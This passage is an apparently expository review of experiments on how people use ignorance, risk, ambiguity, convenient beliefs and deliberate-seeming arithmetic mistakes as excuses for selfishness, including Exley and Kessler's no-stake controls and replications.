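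They ran six studies with 6,421 participants in total. The first had 800 participants on the online labour platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, with payments a tenth of the original ones. Participants had to answer questions about the rules correctly before playing. Of those with a stake, 67% left the payoffs unread, compared with 54% of those without one. On this comparison, image concerns account for 13 of the 67 percentage points, or 19% of the unread payoffs.

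Many earlier studies had instead inferred the role of image from the gap between the share of people who leave the payoffs unread and the share who are selfish when they know the payoffs. In Exley and Kessler's first study, 33% were selfish with full information, which made the gap 34 points. By that method, image would account for 51% of the cases in which people left the payoffs unread.

The gap can understate how much ignorance is due to protecting one's image, because it leaves out selfish people who stay ignorant to feel better about a choice they would have made anyway. It can also overstate the amount, because it counts every fair-minded person who fails to look as protecting her image, even if she was confused or in a hurry. In the five studies that allowed the comparison, the estimate based on the gap was at least about twice the estimate based on the no-stake control.

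| Study | Participants and larger payment | Unread with a stake | Unread without a stake | Due to image, by no-stake control | Due to image, by the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Online, $0.60 | 67% | 54% | 19% | 51% |
| 2 | Online, $0.60 | 72% | 55% | 24% | 56% |
| 3 | Online, $0.60 | 65% | 51% | 22% | 51% |
| 4 | Students in a laboratory, $6 | 62% | 41% | 34% | Not measured |
| 5 | Online, $0.60 | 65% | 56% | 14% | 40% |
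| 6 | Online, $6 | 73% | 52% | 29% | 55% |

Removing the stake reduced the share of unread payoffs in all six studies, though in Study 5 the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Some people seem to avoid the information because of what it would mean for them, but between 66% and 86% of the unread payoffs remained when that motive could not apply. The two highest estimates for image come from the two studies with $6 payments, so image may matter more when there is more to gain. Exley and Kessler advise against reading much into the exact percentages.

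The same studies also suggest that some of the fall in generosity has little to do with excuses. When the decision maker had no stake, taking A in a conflict gave one stranger ten cents more and another forty cents less. Few people did this when they knew the payoffs, but hiding the payoffs unless people asked to see them raised the share taking A by 13, 16 and 8 percentage points in the first three studies. When the decision maker had a stake, the increases were 23, 27 and 20 points. By this rough comparison, around half of the apparent increase in selfishness would have happened even if the decision maker had nothing to gain.

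The estimate for image may be too high, because removing the stake also affects people who are selfish and don't mind knowing it. Someone who would always take the extra money has no use for information about the recipient's payoffs while she has a stake. Once the money goes to someone else, she can help a stranger for free and may as well look. Her behaviour changes with the stake even though she never wanted an excuse. In an appendix, Exley and Kessler allow the value of the information to differ between conditions and conclude that the no-stake comparison would, if anything, understate the role of image, but for people like her it would overstate it.

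### When all the money is one's own

The no-stake control may make image seem less important than it is. People may pay less attention when none of the money is theirs, and inattentive people are more likely to skip the information, so the control would have too many unread payoffs.

Exley and Kessler addressed this with a second control, called Self/Self. The decision maker received both payments, described to her as "Amount 1" and "Amount 2", so she had more money at stake than in the usual game but could not be selfish towards anyone. In Study 5, 65% left the payoffs unread in the usual game, compared with 56% in the no-stake control and 55% in Self/Self.

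They use a simple model to show how the two controls put limits on the effect of image. Let a be the share of people who pay attention, p the chance that an inattentive person leaves the payoffs unread, and F the share of attentive people who do so:

Share unread = (1 − a) · p + a · F

Image raises F only in the usual game. If a is the same in the usual game and a control, inattentive people affect both shares equally, so the difference between the shares is the effect of image. But if people pay more attention when they have more money at stake, a is lowest in the no-stake control and highest in Self/Self. In that case, if inattentive people skip the information more often than attentive people with no image to protect, comparing the usual game with the no-stake control understates the effect of image, and comparing it with Self/Self overstates it. Exley and Kessler think it likely that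 inattentive people do skip more often, because two of the three buttons on the screen skip the information, so somebody clicking at random would skip it two thirds of the time.

The two comparisons give limits of 9 and 10 percentage points, or 14% and 15% of the unread payoffs. Because these limits are so close, differences in attention between the conditions cannot have distorted the estimate much. The small effect in Study 5 is still uncertain because each share comes from a limited sample.

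In Self/Self, a person who took A without looking would earn 90 cents on average, while one who looked and then picked the better option would earn $1.05. More than half of the participants didn't click to find out their own payoffs, which meant giving up an average of at least 15 cents on a task that paid about a dollar. People don't need an excuse for earning less, so inattention, laziness and confusion must be common in this game.

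### Other reasons for not looking

Exley and Kessler also asked why people left the payoffs unread when they had nothing to hide. People may dislike making trade-offs, even between strangers. Or they may fear learning for certain that interests conflict, because they prefer the outcomes available when interests agree.

To test whether people were avoiding trade-offs or bad news, the researchers reduced the larger payment from 60 cents to 50. The choice then no longer affected the decision maker's own payment, and the other person could always get 50 cents if the decision maker picked the right option. This removed the trade-off, and neither payoff table was better news than the other. The share of people who left the payoffs unread fell from 54% to 44% across Studies 2 and 3. A dislike of trade-offs or bad news may therefore explain some of the behaviour, but many people still didn't look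 when looking could only help a stranger.

Indifference is not a good explanation for why most people leave free information unread. When Exley and Kessler told participants the new payoffs, 92% chose the option that was better for the stranger. With the original payoffs and no conflict, 97% of informed participants chose the option that was better for both people. Most participants were willing to use the information when they were given it but did not seek it out.

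### Defaults and active choice

In the standard game, leaving the information unread is the default, because a participant can choose A or B without deciding whether to look. Zachary Grossman varied the default in an experiment published in 2014. Grossman and Hua report that the share of people who stayed ignorant fell sharply when they had to choose explicitly between looking and not looking, and fell again when the game revealed the payoffs unless they opted out.

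This may be because a person who has clicked a button to stay ignorant can no longer tell herself that she just didn't get round to looking, which makes ignorance a worse excuse. Or the button may simply make her notice the information. Grossman and Hua favour the idea that ignorance is strategic, partly because people readily overcome the default when ignorance no longer serves as an excuse, as they did in the timing experiment at Santa Barbara.

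To separate the explanations, Exley and Kessler required people who had no stake to decide on one screen whether to look at the information, before choosing between A and B on another. With the 50-cent payoffs, the share who left the information unread fell from 45% to 20%. These participants had no use for an excuse, so the added screen must have had its effect for some other reason. It may have reduced confusion by separating the two decisions. It also gave lazy participants less to gain from skipping the information, because they had to go on to another screen either way.

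In the usual game with a stake, active choice reduced the share of unread payoffs from 65% to 21%, a fall of 44 points, compared with 25 points in the version without a stake. The extra 19 points may mean that active choice weakens an excuse as well as attracting attention, but they are only a rough guide because the two versions used different payoffs and participants. Fairness also returned to about its level under full information. When interests conflicted, 40% of participants who had to make an active choice took A, compared with 39% of those with full information.

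Requiring an active choice does not always reduce ignorance. In Larson and Capra's replication, dictators had to open a folder either way, and about half still left the payoffs unread. Screen layout also has inconsistent effects. Grossman and Hua describe a 2025 experiment in which people looked much more often when they decided whether to look on one screen and chose the payment on another, even though ignorance was still the default. In Grossman's earlier work, combined and separate screens produced nearly identical results.

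Anyone using this game to measure excuses therefore needs to design the buttons carefully. Replacing a passive default with an active choice changed the share of unread payoffs by more than removing the decision maker's stake did in any of Exley and Kessler's six studies. If two versions of the game differ in both layout and stake, a difference in behaviour is weak evidence about motives.

### The same people in different versions

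Each of Exley and Kessler's participants played only one version, so their studies show the average effect of a stake but not which individuals responded to it. Pesch and colleagues instead had the same people make several decisions over about ten days. They recruited 878 participants on Mechanical Turk and used charities as recipients.

In one version, participants divided money between themselves and a charity, and 22.5% left the payoffs unread. In another, they had no stake and chose between dividing money fairly between two charities and dividing it efficiently, which gave more in total. There, 20.4% left the payoffs unread. In the last version, they again had no stake, but one option was better, so there was no trade-off, and 13.5% left the payoffs unread. The difference between the first two shares was not statistically significant.

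Hiding information also changed people's choices by a similar amount in the first two versions. When participants had a stake in the outcome, being able to stay ignorant made them 12.1 percentage points less likely to choose the prosocial option. When they had no stake, it made them 12.5 points more likely to choose the efficient option over the fair one. In the version with no trade-off, it raised the share choosing the worse option by 5.7 points.

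Applied to these averages, Exley and Kessler's method would attribute only 9% of the unread payoffs in the first version to image. Tho Pesch and colleagues argue that this is too low. Their data on individuals suggest that two groups partly cancel out in the average: some people left the information unread only when they had a stake, while others did so only when choosing between fairness and efficiency for two charities. The second group was also more prosocial than the first. They may have found both options defensible and been content to leave the choice to chance.

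Among the people who left the payoffs unread when they had a stake, the researchers found these patterns:

| Which payoffs the person left unread | Share | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only those in the version with a stake | 41% | Possibly an excuse |
| Those in both versions with a trade-off | 19% | Dislike of trade-offs |
| Those in all three versions | 33% | Inattention |

Even the 41% is too high as an estimate of excuse-making. Of the people who avoided the information only when they had a stake, 43% were also selfish with full information, so they may have had no use for it. Another 52% were prosocial when they knew the consequences and selfish when they could avoid knowing. This second group made up 21% of everyone who left the payoffs unread when they had a stake, within the 14% to 34% range that Exley and Kessler found by a different method.

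These labels are less certain for any one person, because each participant chose whether to look only once in each version. Someone who decided at random, with equal probability, would have a one in eight chance of avoiding the information only in the version with a stake, and would then count as a possible excuse-maker. Randomness is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, because 17% of participants switched from prosocial to selfish when they could stay ignorant, and only 3% switched the other way.

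The people who became selfish in this way scored between the consistently prosocial and the consistently selfish on a standard measure of how much weight people give to others' payoffs. The self-signalling model predicts this, because in that model moderates are the ones who use ignorance as an excuse. But people who are nearly indifferent between a fair and a selfish option are also most easily swayed by inattention or a confusing screen, so the moderate scores do not settle which explanation is right.

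## Risk, ambiguity and convenient beliefs as excuses

A dictator who leaves the payoffs unread can say she didn't know. People who have read everything can still use other excuses. Someone who declines to donate because a few of the charity's parcels go missing can say she hates waste, and a man who keeps money he could have shared can say the other person would have cheated him. These reasons sound innocent because plenty of people hate waste or distrust strangers when they have nothing to gain by it. A no-stake control can help show whether someone is using such a reason as an excuse.

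### A favourable view of unknown odds

Most people dislike ambiguity, so they usually prefer a bet with a known one in two chance of winning to a similar bet with unknown odds. Haisley and Weber (2010), in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, built a dictator game around this dislike. Each dictator chose between a fairly equal split and an unfair option that gave the recipient less and made the recipient's payment depend on a lottery. Some dictators knew that the lottery had a one in two chance of paying out. Others faced an ambiguous lottery with the same actual distribution of outcomes.

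Dictators chose the unfair option more often when the odds were unknown, although a dictator who dislikes ambiguity and cares about the recipient should be more reluctant to choose it then. They also overestimated the recipient's expected payoff from the ambiguous lottery. Suppose a lottery pays $4 half the time, so it is worth $2 on average. If nobody has stated the odds, a dictator can tell herself that the chance is probably nearer 70%, which would make the lottery worth $2.80 and the unfair option less unfair. An earlier version of the paper, *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness* (2005), reports that dictators overestimated the payoff even though they could earn money for accurate estimates.

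The extra unfairness disappeared when dictators had first expressed their attitudes to ambiguity without a motive to favour it. Those attitudes were negative. This fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, since someone who has just shown that she distrusts unknown odds will find it harder to justify believing they are good for somebody else. Perhaps thinking about the ambiguous lottery beforehand also cleared up some confusion, but confusion alone doesn't explain why unknown odds looked attractive only to dictators who stood to gain from them.

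Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2019), in *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving*, make two objections. The first is that the dictators gave their estimates after choosing, so they may have inflated them to feel better about a choice they had made for other reasons. This is a fair criticism of the estimates, but it doesn't explain the choices. The second is that ambiguity may simply have made generosity seem less valuable. This objection seems weaker, because the ambiguous lottery was part of the unfair option, so an ordinary dislike of ambiguity would have pushed dictators towards the fair one.

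### The same lottery at two prices

Haisley and Weber compared different people, whereas Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, had the same people value the same lottery twice, once when they had to trade off money for themselves against money for a charity and once when they did not.

The participants were 100 Stanford undergraduates. They first made 16 choices between $10 for themselves and a donation to the American Red Cross, which rose from $0 to $30 in steps of $2. The point where a student switched to the donation gave X, the donation that was worth as much to her as $10 of her own. The average X was $17.30 among the 57 students for whom Exley could estimate it. Of the other 43, 42 never switched, and Exley left them out of the main analysis.

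The lotteries then used that exchange rate. A self lottery paid the student $10 with some probability and otherwise nothing, and a charity lottery paid the Red Cross X dollars on the same terms. Students compared each lottery with a list of rising certain amounts, and the point where they switched showed what the lottery was worth to them. They did this for seven probabilities, from 5% to 95%. In some lists, the certain amount went to the same party as the lottery, so there was no trade-off between the student and the charity. In others, it went to the other party.

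A student whose X is $16 values $10 for herself and $16 for the Red Cross equally, so under standard expected-utility theory she should also value a half chance of one as much as a half chance of the other. If she treats a half chance as worth half the prize, she should value the charity lottery as much as a certain $8 for the Red Cross or a certain $5 for herself. Her generosity doesn't affect this prediction, because X already reflects it. A less generous student would have a higher X, and her charity lottery would have a larger prize to match.

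The table shows roughly what students thought a half chance was worth, as a percentage of the prize for certain.

| | Certain money for the student | Certain money for the Red Cross |
|---|---|---|
| **Self lottery** | 50% (no trade-off) | 60% (trade-off) |
| **Charity lottery** | 40% (trade-off) | 50% (no trade-off) |

Students treated the two lotteries almost identically when there was no trade-off between themselves and the charity. When there was a trade-off, they became more cautious about the charity's risk and less cautious about their own, and both changes left them with more money. A student who matched these averages and had an X of $16 would take $4.50 for herself over a half chance of $16 for the Red Cross, as if that chance were worth only $4. She would also refuse a certain $9 for the Red Cross to keep a half chance of $10 for herself.

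When the chance that the Red Cross would get nothing rose from zero to 5%, the value participants placed on the charity lottery fell by 8% without a trade-off and by 32% with one. Across all seven probabilities, the trade-off raised the value they placed on self lotteries by 5 percentage points and lowered the value they placed on charity lotteries by 10.

The choices between a risky donation and a certain one are a no-stake control, because they show how students felt about the charity's risk when they had no use for an excuse. The changes in the self lotteries rule out another explanation, that students suspected the experimenters would cheat the Red Cross or the Red Cross would waste the money. Such suspicions could make a charity lottery less attractive, but they wouldn't make students more willing to gamble with their own $10.

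### Is there a stable preference underneath?

The students' choices also imply inconsistent rankings. Exley compared the self lottery and the charity lottery when each had a 95% chance of paying out. When the lotteries were measured against certain money for the student, 72% of students valued the charity lottery below the self lottery. When they were measured against certain money for the Red Cross, 63% valued the charity lottery at least as highly as the self lottery. 42% of students ranked the charity lottery lower by one measure and at least as high by the other, which no fixed ranking of the options can produce. However, the 42% includes ties, and students could only give their valuations in steps of 5% of the prize, so rounding may account for some of these reversals.

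Exley suggests that people's preferences may depend on whether their options give them an excuse. Another possibility is that people learn less about their own generosity from a choice that involves risk. Someone who takes $5 over a certain donation has to see herself as preferring the $5, but if the donation might have come to nothing, she can see herself as careful. Bénabou and Henkel cite the experiment as an example of self-image affecting private decisions, and Exley did keep the students' choices anonymous.

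If the students were making excuses, we might expect the same students to use other excuses too. At the end of the session, they played a version of the hidden-information game with the Red Cross as recipient. Exley labelled 20% of all participants "wigglers" because they chose the fair option when they knew interests conflicted, but left the payoffs unread and took the potentially selfish option when the payoffs were hidden. Another 35% were generous, meaning they chose the fair option in a known conflict and looked at the payoffs when these were hidden.

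Exley's estimates imply that a trade-off lowered the value of charity lotteries by about 6 percentage points among generous students and about 15 among wigglers. This suggests that one tendency lies behind both kinds of behaviour. The evidence is not strong, because only about 14 of the 57 students in the main analysis were wigglers, and they did not differ significantly from generous students in how they valued their own lotteries. Not every student used risk as an excuse. The average change was self-serving for 65% of students, compared with the roughly 50% expected from random variation alone.

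Exley repeated the study with 44 students and made another participant the recipient instead of the Red Cross. When students faced a trade-off between their own payoff and their partner's, they valued lotteries that paid themselves about 10 percentage points more and lotteries that paid their partner about 12 points less. The effects were not significantly larger than in the charity study, and the analysis included only 29 students, but they show that the result does not depend on doubts about charities.

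### Is ambiguity a better excuse than risk?

Haisley and Weber's result suggests that people can make excuses more easily when odds are unknown than when they are known. Garcia and colleagues tested this by repeating Exley's procedure with both known and unknown odds. They recruited 200 participants in France and let each choose one of three well-known charities. Some lotteries had a known 50% chance of paying out. For others, participants knew only that the chance lay between 25% and 75%, or knew nothing about it. The researchers excluded 22 participants who switched back and forth in the first list, which left 178.

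Of these, 71 never gave up €10 for themselves, even for a €30 donation. How the researchers treat these people greatly affects the results. A participant might value €10 for herself as much as a €60 donation, but the list stops at €30, so the researchers record her X as €30. If she behaves consistently, a half chance of €10 for herself is worth €5 to her, or €30 for the charity. Because €30 is also her recorded X, the researchers calculate that she values her own lottery at 100% of the prize instead of 50%. A half chance of €30 for the charity is worth €2.50 to her, so they record 25% instead of 50%. She therefore appears to be making excuses in both directions, although her choices show only that she isn't very generous.

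Garcia and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that leaving such people out creates another, because more selfish participants are also more prone to excuses. They therefore report the results both with and without them. The table shows how much a trade-off changed the value of each lottery, in percentage points.

| | All 178 participants | Without the 71 who never gave |
|---|---|---|
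| **Self lottery, known odds** | +28 | +17 |
| **Self lottery, unknown odds** | +30 | +21 |
| **Charity lottery, known odds** | −9 | −3 |
| **Charity lottery, unknown odds** | −7 | −1 |

The effect on self lotteries is large in both columns. The effect on charity lotteries is statistically significant only in the first column, where the measurement problem inflates the estimates. The second column is the closer comparison with Exley's main results, and there the replication supports the result for self lotteries but not the one for charity lotteries. The charity result is the closer of the two to ordinary giving, where the donor knows what she is giving up but not what good it will do.

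Garcia and colleagues suggest that their participants valued fewer different lotteries than Exley's, and so may have remembered and repeated their earlier answers. But that should also have shrunk the effect on self lotteries, which was larger than in Exley's study. A simpler possibility is that the true effect on charity lotteries is smaller than Exley's estimate from 57 students. The results for the 107 participants in the second column are compatible with a modest effect, a fall of up to about 8 points when the odds are known.

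Unknown odds made people value all the lotteries less, as expected from the usual dislike of ambiguity, but did not noticeably change the effect of the trade-off. Among all participants, when the odds were unknown, that effect was 1.5 points larger for self lotteries and 2.3 points smaller for charity lotteries, but neither difference was statistically significant. Giving people no information about the odds made no clear difference compared with giving them a range of 25% to 75%. Elena Cettolin, Arno Riedl and Giang Tran also found that dictators behaved similarly under risk and ambiguity, in a 2017 experiment cited by Garcia and colleagues.

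These results don't necessarily contradict Haisley and Weber's. In their game the uncertain payment was part of the selfish option, so a dictator who wanted an excuse had to be optimistic about the odds, and unknown odds leave more room for optimism. In the charity lotteries the uncertain payment was the generous option, so the excuse required pessimism, and a known one in two chance of failure may already be reason enough to keep the money. The French participants also valued lotteries with no trade-off in the same session, which could have held them to their ordinary attitudes, as happened with Haisley and Weber's dictators. But Garcia and colleagues checked this and found that whether participants had already valued a lottery for themselves made no difference.

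### Convenient beliefs about the other person

Beliefs about other people can also serve as excuses. Taking someone's money seems less unfair if he is dishonest. In *Conveniently Upset* (2015), Rafael Di Tella, Ricardo Perez-Truglia and colleagues tested whether people come to think worse of someone they can profit from. They changed the dictator game so that the recipient could also behave badly, by accepting a side payment that benefited him but shrank the total for both players. Some dictators could take more of the recipient's tokens than others.

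Dictators who could take more did so, and they were also more likely to believe that the recipient would accept the side payment. The recipients were no worse in one group than in the other, so the difference in beliefs seems to come from how much the dictators stood to gain. This difference alone does not show whether the dictators who could take more were too cynical or the others were too trusting.

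*On self-serving strategic beliefs* (Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber, 2019) tested whether people invent bad motives for others to justify taking their money. It used a different game, in which a player could take money from an opponent to prevent the opponent from doing harm later. Players had a reason to believe the worst of their opponents and neutral third parties did not, but the two groups held similar beliefs. In that game, at least, people who took money seem to have been no more cynical than anyone else, so the evidence that people invent bad motives for others is less consistent than the evidence that they adjust their view of risk.

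### Uncertainty about what money is worth to others

A dictator knows what a dollar is worth to her but can only guess what it is worth to a stranger. None of these experiments accounts for that uncertainty. Chakraborty and Henkel (2025) argue in *The Role of Interpersonal Uncertainty in Prosocial Behavior* that it explains some apparent selfishness. A cautious person who cares about both people equally may still favour herself because she is surer of the benefit.

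To test this, they designed a version of the dictator game in which the participant's choices affect nobody else. In the ordinary version, participants divided gift-card money between themselves and another person, and kept 69% on average. In the other version, nobody received the gift cards. The researchers had measured how much each person would pay for one, and paid the participant according to those values. If she would pay 80 cents for each dollar of gift card, she earned 80 cents for every dollar she allocated to herself. For every dollar she allocated to the other person, she earned whatever that person would pay.

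In this version, participants received all the earnings, so selfishness gave them no reason to favour themselves. They still allocated 64% to themselves. Those who kept more in one version also tended to keep more in the other (a correlation of 0.71). Participants who reported being less sure of the other person's valuation also favoured themselves more.

Another experiment supports the idea that people are averse to this kind of uncertainty. Participants divided money between members of two groups and saw how much the people in each group valued it. With no other information about the groups, they gave 60% of the money to the group whose members' valuations varied less.

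Relative to an equal split, participants favoured themselves by 19 percentage points in the real dictator game and by 14 in the version without social consequences. At face value, uncertainty could account for about three quarters of the self-favouring. This is probably an overestimate, since some participants may have carried over the habit of putting themselves first into a task where it served no purpose. Participants did respond strongly to changes in incentives, which is evidence against simple confusion, but Chakraborty and Henkel tested this in a related task about dividing money between two other people.

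If they are right, a dictator who keeps most of the money may be more generous than she looks. This weakens inferences of selfishness from a single division of money more than it weakens experiments that compare the same payoffs with and without an excuse. An ambiguous lottery gave Haisley and Weber's dictators no more reason to doubt what money was worth to the recipient than an unambiguous one did. In Exley's design, a student who is unsure how much good a donation does will ask for a larger one in the first list, so her X already accounts for her doubt.

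Chakraborty and Henkel cite a 2018 study by Kappes and colleagues that varied how much participants knew about the recipient's wealth. Its results went against the idea that people use such uncertainty as an excuse to be selfish, for example by telling themselves that the recipient probably doesn't need the money.

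## Mistakes people make only when they pay

A dictator who hasn't looked at the payoffs doesn't know what the recipient will get, and a donor who says she dislikes risk may be telling the truth. In a 1979 experiment by Snyder and colleagues, participants were more likely to avoid watching a film alongside a disabled person when they could claim they just preferred a different film. All these excuses depend on real uncertainty about either the consequences of the choice or the reason for it.

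A motivated error is a mistake that appears, or grows, when it benefits the person who makes it. Suppose someone would choose a charity donation of 55 + 55 + 55 + 55 cents over some money for herself, but takes the money when the donation is written as 55 + 55 + 55 + 55 + 0 cents. She has all the information, and no sensible preference about money depends on adding zero to a sum. The only innocent explanation is that she got confused, so her apparent confusion serves as the excuse that uncertainty would otherwise provide.

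In *Motivated Errors*, Exley and Kessler (2019) looked for such mistakes in three sets of experiments with more than 4,200 participants on Mechanical Turk. A 2022 version covers 5,432 participants, and the *American Economic Review* published the paper in 2024. The detailed results below are from the 2019 version.

### Adding a zero

In the first study, each participant made 48 choices between a fixed payment and a "bundle" of four or five amounts that added up to a donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Amounts in a bundle could be zero, and those that weren't were all the same value, between 51 and 59 cents. Participants had to uncover all the amounts before choosing. The researchers also offered 12 of the four-amount bundles in two longer versions, one with a fifth amount of zero and one with a fifth amount above zero.

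The fixed payment went to the participant. To make the choices close, the researchers matched it to the estimated value she placed on a 150-cent donation, much as Exley did in her lottery study. For example, she might choose between 60 cents for herself and 165 cents for the charity. An inaccurate estimate would make all the bundles look better or worse, but it would not give her a reason to care about the zero.

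Participants chose the original four-amount bundles 58% of the time. Adding a zero as a fifth amount lowered this share by 6 percentage points, while adding 51 to 59 cents instead raised it by 11 points. The zero didn't change a bundle's value, yet it deterred people about half as much as the extra money attracted them.

In the no-stake control, where the fixed payment was 150 cents for the same charity, the zero had no detectable effect, while real money raised the share choosing the bundle by 28 points. The zero also had no effect when both the bundle and the fixed payment went to the participant.

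A participant who liked both options equally might use the zero to break the tie. But this can't explain reversals at two different donation totals, because she could not be indifferent between her fixed payment and both donations. With a stake, 29% of participants reversed at two or more totals, accepting a bundle but refusing the same bundle with a zero added, compared with 14% without a stake. Ordinary inconsistency seems to explain some of these reversals, since some participants made them even without a stake, but not all of them.

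### Unlucky charities and larger numbers

In the second study, each amount in a bundle went to a different state chapter of Make-A-Wish. Participants knew that any chapter not on the list would get nothing. Adding a chapter with a donation of zero therefore gave them no new information, but it still made them less willing to give.

In the third study, each participant made one main choice, between a 200-cent donation and a fixed payment. Some saw the donation described as 200 cents. Others saw it as "the smaller of" 400 cents and 200 cents, as 400 − 200 cents, or as 50 + 50 + 50 + 50 + 0 cents. The table shows roughly how each change affected the share of participants who chose the donation. For the no-stake control, it shows the effect on the share who chose the larger or differently described donation.

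| Change in the description | With a stake | Without a stake |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a zero to the sum | 58% → 52% | 62% → 63% |
| Naming a chapter that gets nothing | 42% → 33% | 58% → 54% |
| Smaller of 400 and 200, instead of 200 | 80% → 69% | 93% → 93% |
| 400 − 200, instead of 200 | 80% → 70% | 93% → 94% |
| 50 + 50 + 50 + 50 + 0, instead of 200 | 80% → 60% | 93% → 88% |

Two of the changes, naming a chapter that got nothing and writing out a long sum, also led some people without a stake to give less. Having a stake made these mistakes more common. The other three changes had an effect only when participants could keep the money.

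The 400 cents made participants less willing to give, seemingly because the 200-cent donation looked small by comparison. Exley and Kessler call this effect anchoring, but anchoring usually means that people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, which would have made the donation seem larger and more attractive.

### What people can do when asked directly

To check whether people could do the arithmetic, Exley and Kessler asked another 100 participants to add up each of 12 bundles, with a 25-cent bonus for getting a randomly chosen one right. Participants answered correctly 98% of the time without the extra zero and 99% with it.

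Comparing what a decision maker can do when asked directly with what it chooses when it has a stake could be useful for testing any decision maker, including a language model, because someone who can do a sum may still act as if she can't. But the participants who did the sums were not the ones who chose between themselves and the charity, and they had a bonus for accuracy. The no-stake control partly addresses this, since its participants, like those who chose between themselves and the charity, had no accuracy bonus, and they still ignored the zero.

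Practice, attention and a simpler display should reduce the mistakes if they came from ordinary confusion. Practice did not help. If anything, the zero had a larger effect later in each block of decisions. To test attention, the researchers ran a version that made uncovering most of the amounts optional. Participants uncovered all of them in 44% of the decisions, and in those decisions the zero lowered the share choosing the donation by 11 percentage points. That figure may exaggerate the effect among attentive people, because someone keen to give could stop clicking once she had seen enough money. Still, participants who had uncovered every amount can hardly have overlooked the money in the bundle.

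A simpler display helped in the first study. When the screen showed the total, the effect of the zero fell from 6 points to 3, which was still statistically significant. In the last version, participants also had to type the total correctly before each choice, and the effect fell to 2 points, which was no longer significant. Exley and Kessler conclude that only this version eliminated the error. But the difference between 3 points and 2 is too small to show that typing the total works much better than displaying it.

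Displaying the total made little difference in the second study, where the effect was 8 points instead of 9. Some participants may have cared about how the money was spread across chapters, which a total doesn't show.

### Is the choice simply easier without a stake?

In the main no-stake control, both options benefit the same charity, so participants can find the better one by adding up the amounts. A participant with a stake also has to decide how much she values her own money relative to the charity's. A zero might make a donation feel slightly disappointing, and that feeling could tip a close decision even if she didn't want an excuse.

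Exley and Kessler tested this in the second study by sending the fixed payment to a different charity. Participants still had to choose between two recipients but had nothing to gain themselves. Naming a chapter that got nothing lowered the share choosing the bundle by a statistically insignificant 1 point, compared with 9 points when participants could keep the fixed payment. This is good evidence that a difficult trade-off alone didn't produce the mistake. The 2019 version has no similar control for the added zero or the 400-cent comparison, so the difficulty of the trade-off might still partly explain those results.

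Miscalculation is a less plausible explanation of the zero effect. If the zero made people add the money up wrong, the mistake should have been easiest to see in the no-stake control, where people's choices followed the amounts more closely. Real money raised the share choosing the bundle by 28 percentage points when people had no stake and by only 11 when they had one.

An additional experiment used a harder task to test for correlation neglect, the mistake of treating overlapping pieces of information as independent. When participants learned about a 200-cent donation through correlated information, the share choosing it fell from 79% to 49% with a stake, but from 93% to 25% without one. So many people made the mistake without a stake that the experiment could not show whether anyone used it as an excuse. The design needs a task hard enough that confusion is believable, but easy enough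 that people with nothing to gain usually get it right.

In the 2022 version, Exley and Kessler report that selfish motives can either worsen or reduce errors related to correlation neglect and anchoring. A reduction makes sense when the error would make a donation look larger than it is, because someone who wants to keep the money then has a reason to work out the right amount.

Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024), in *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, checked the published analysis for the Institute for Replication. Using the original data and code, they reproduced every result in the paper and its online appendices exactly. But they could not thoroughly test whether the results would hold under other reasonable analyses, because essential data on individual participants were missing, the code had too few explanatory notes, and some variable names were ambiguous.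 Their check makes a computing mistake unlikely, but it does not show that new participants would behave the same way.

### Misremembering one's own stinginess

People may also make convenient mistakes about what they have already done. In 2020, researchers reported five experiments with 3,190 participants in which people divided money with five anonymous partners, did something else for a few minutes, and then recalled how much they had given on average. On average, they remembered giving more than they had, even though accurate answers earned a bonus.

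In four of the experiments, participants also said what they considered fair. Those who had given less than that remembered giving more than they had, while those who had met their own standard showed no such bias, even if they had given little. The mistake therefore seems to depend on falling short of one's own standard rather than on the amount given.

There are two innocent explanations. First, people with hazy memories might assume they did what they consider fair. In that case, people who had given more than their standard should have remembered giving less than they did, but they did not. Second, someone who gave almost nothing has little room to err downwards, so even random mistakes would make her seem more generous than she was.

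To address the second explanation, the researchers had 579 new participants repeat the exact transfers of earlier ones and told them they were not responsible for the amounts. Of these, 181 repeated the choices of people who had broken their own standards. The original decision makers overestimated what they had given, but the 181 showed no significant bias, although they had the same amounts to remember and the same room for error.

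Some people in this forced version had to give less than they thought fair. As a group, they still remembered giving more than they had, though the effect was smaller than among people who had chosen freely. The bias appeared among those who said they felt at least partly responsible, with no sign of it among those who felt no responsibility. This fits the idea that people misremember to protect their self-image, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison of identical transfers, because people who felt responsible may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

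The motive here also differs from the one in Exley and Kessler's experiments, where a participant who refuses a donation because of a zero keeps money for herself. A participant who misremembers her gifts has already taken the money and can lose the bonus by answering wrongly, so she can gain only a better image.

### Do people know they are making a mistake?

In Exley and Kessler's experiments, people responded to irrelevant details when they had a stake in the outcome, and mostly ignored those details when they didn't. The results don't show whether people knew what they were doing. One participant might vaguely feel that the sum with the zero is a poor donation and never examine the feeling, while another might know the total and welcome the excuse.

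Exley and Kessler think at least some participants knew they were making mistakes. The mistakes persisted among people who had uncovered every amount, and it seems unlikely that anyone believed the smaller of 400 and 200 was less than 200. These participants may have wanted the experimenters to think they were confused, or wanted a justification that would sound acceptable to others, even though nobody asked for one. They didn't need a mistake to be selfish, since they could have taken their own payment every time.

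Asking people for the total while they choose would not show whether they are confused or keeping up an excuse, since either could lead them to give a wrong answer. Paying them a bonus for the right total before they choose would change the decision itself. If the bonus came afterwards, a right answer would show only that they could do the sum, not that they had done it while choosing.

The memory researchers think the mistakes were probably sincere. They acknowledge that participants might have remembered correctly and given up part of the bonus to claim they had been more generous. They consider this unlikely because the choices were anonymous and participants knew that the experimenters could check their answers.

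Even a bonus for accuracy may not make people report what they believe. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) points out that people often have a stake in the event they are asked about, which can change how much they value the bonus. For example, a football fan might enjoy an extra $5 more on a night when her team wins. She could then overstate its chances to make a larger bonus more likely on that night, even if she privately judges them accurately. An experimenter who ignored this would mistake her answer for wishful thinking. Exley and Kessler's main results avoid the problem because they come from choices rather than reported beliefs, but this also makes them only indirect evidence of what participants believed when they chose.

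## Self-serving judgments of what is fair

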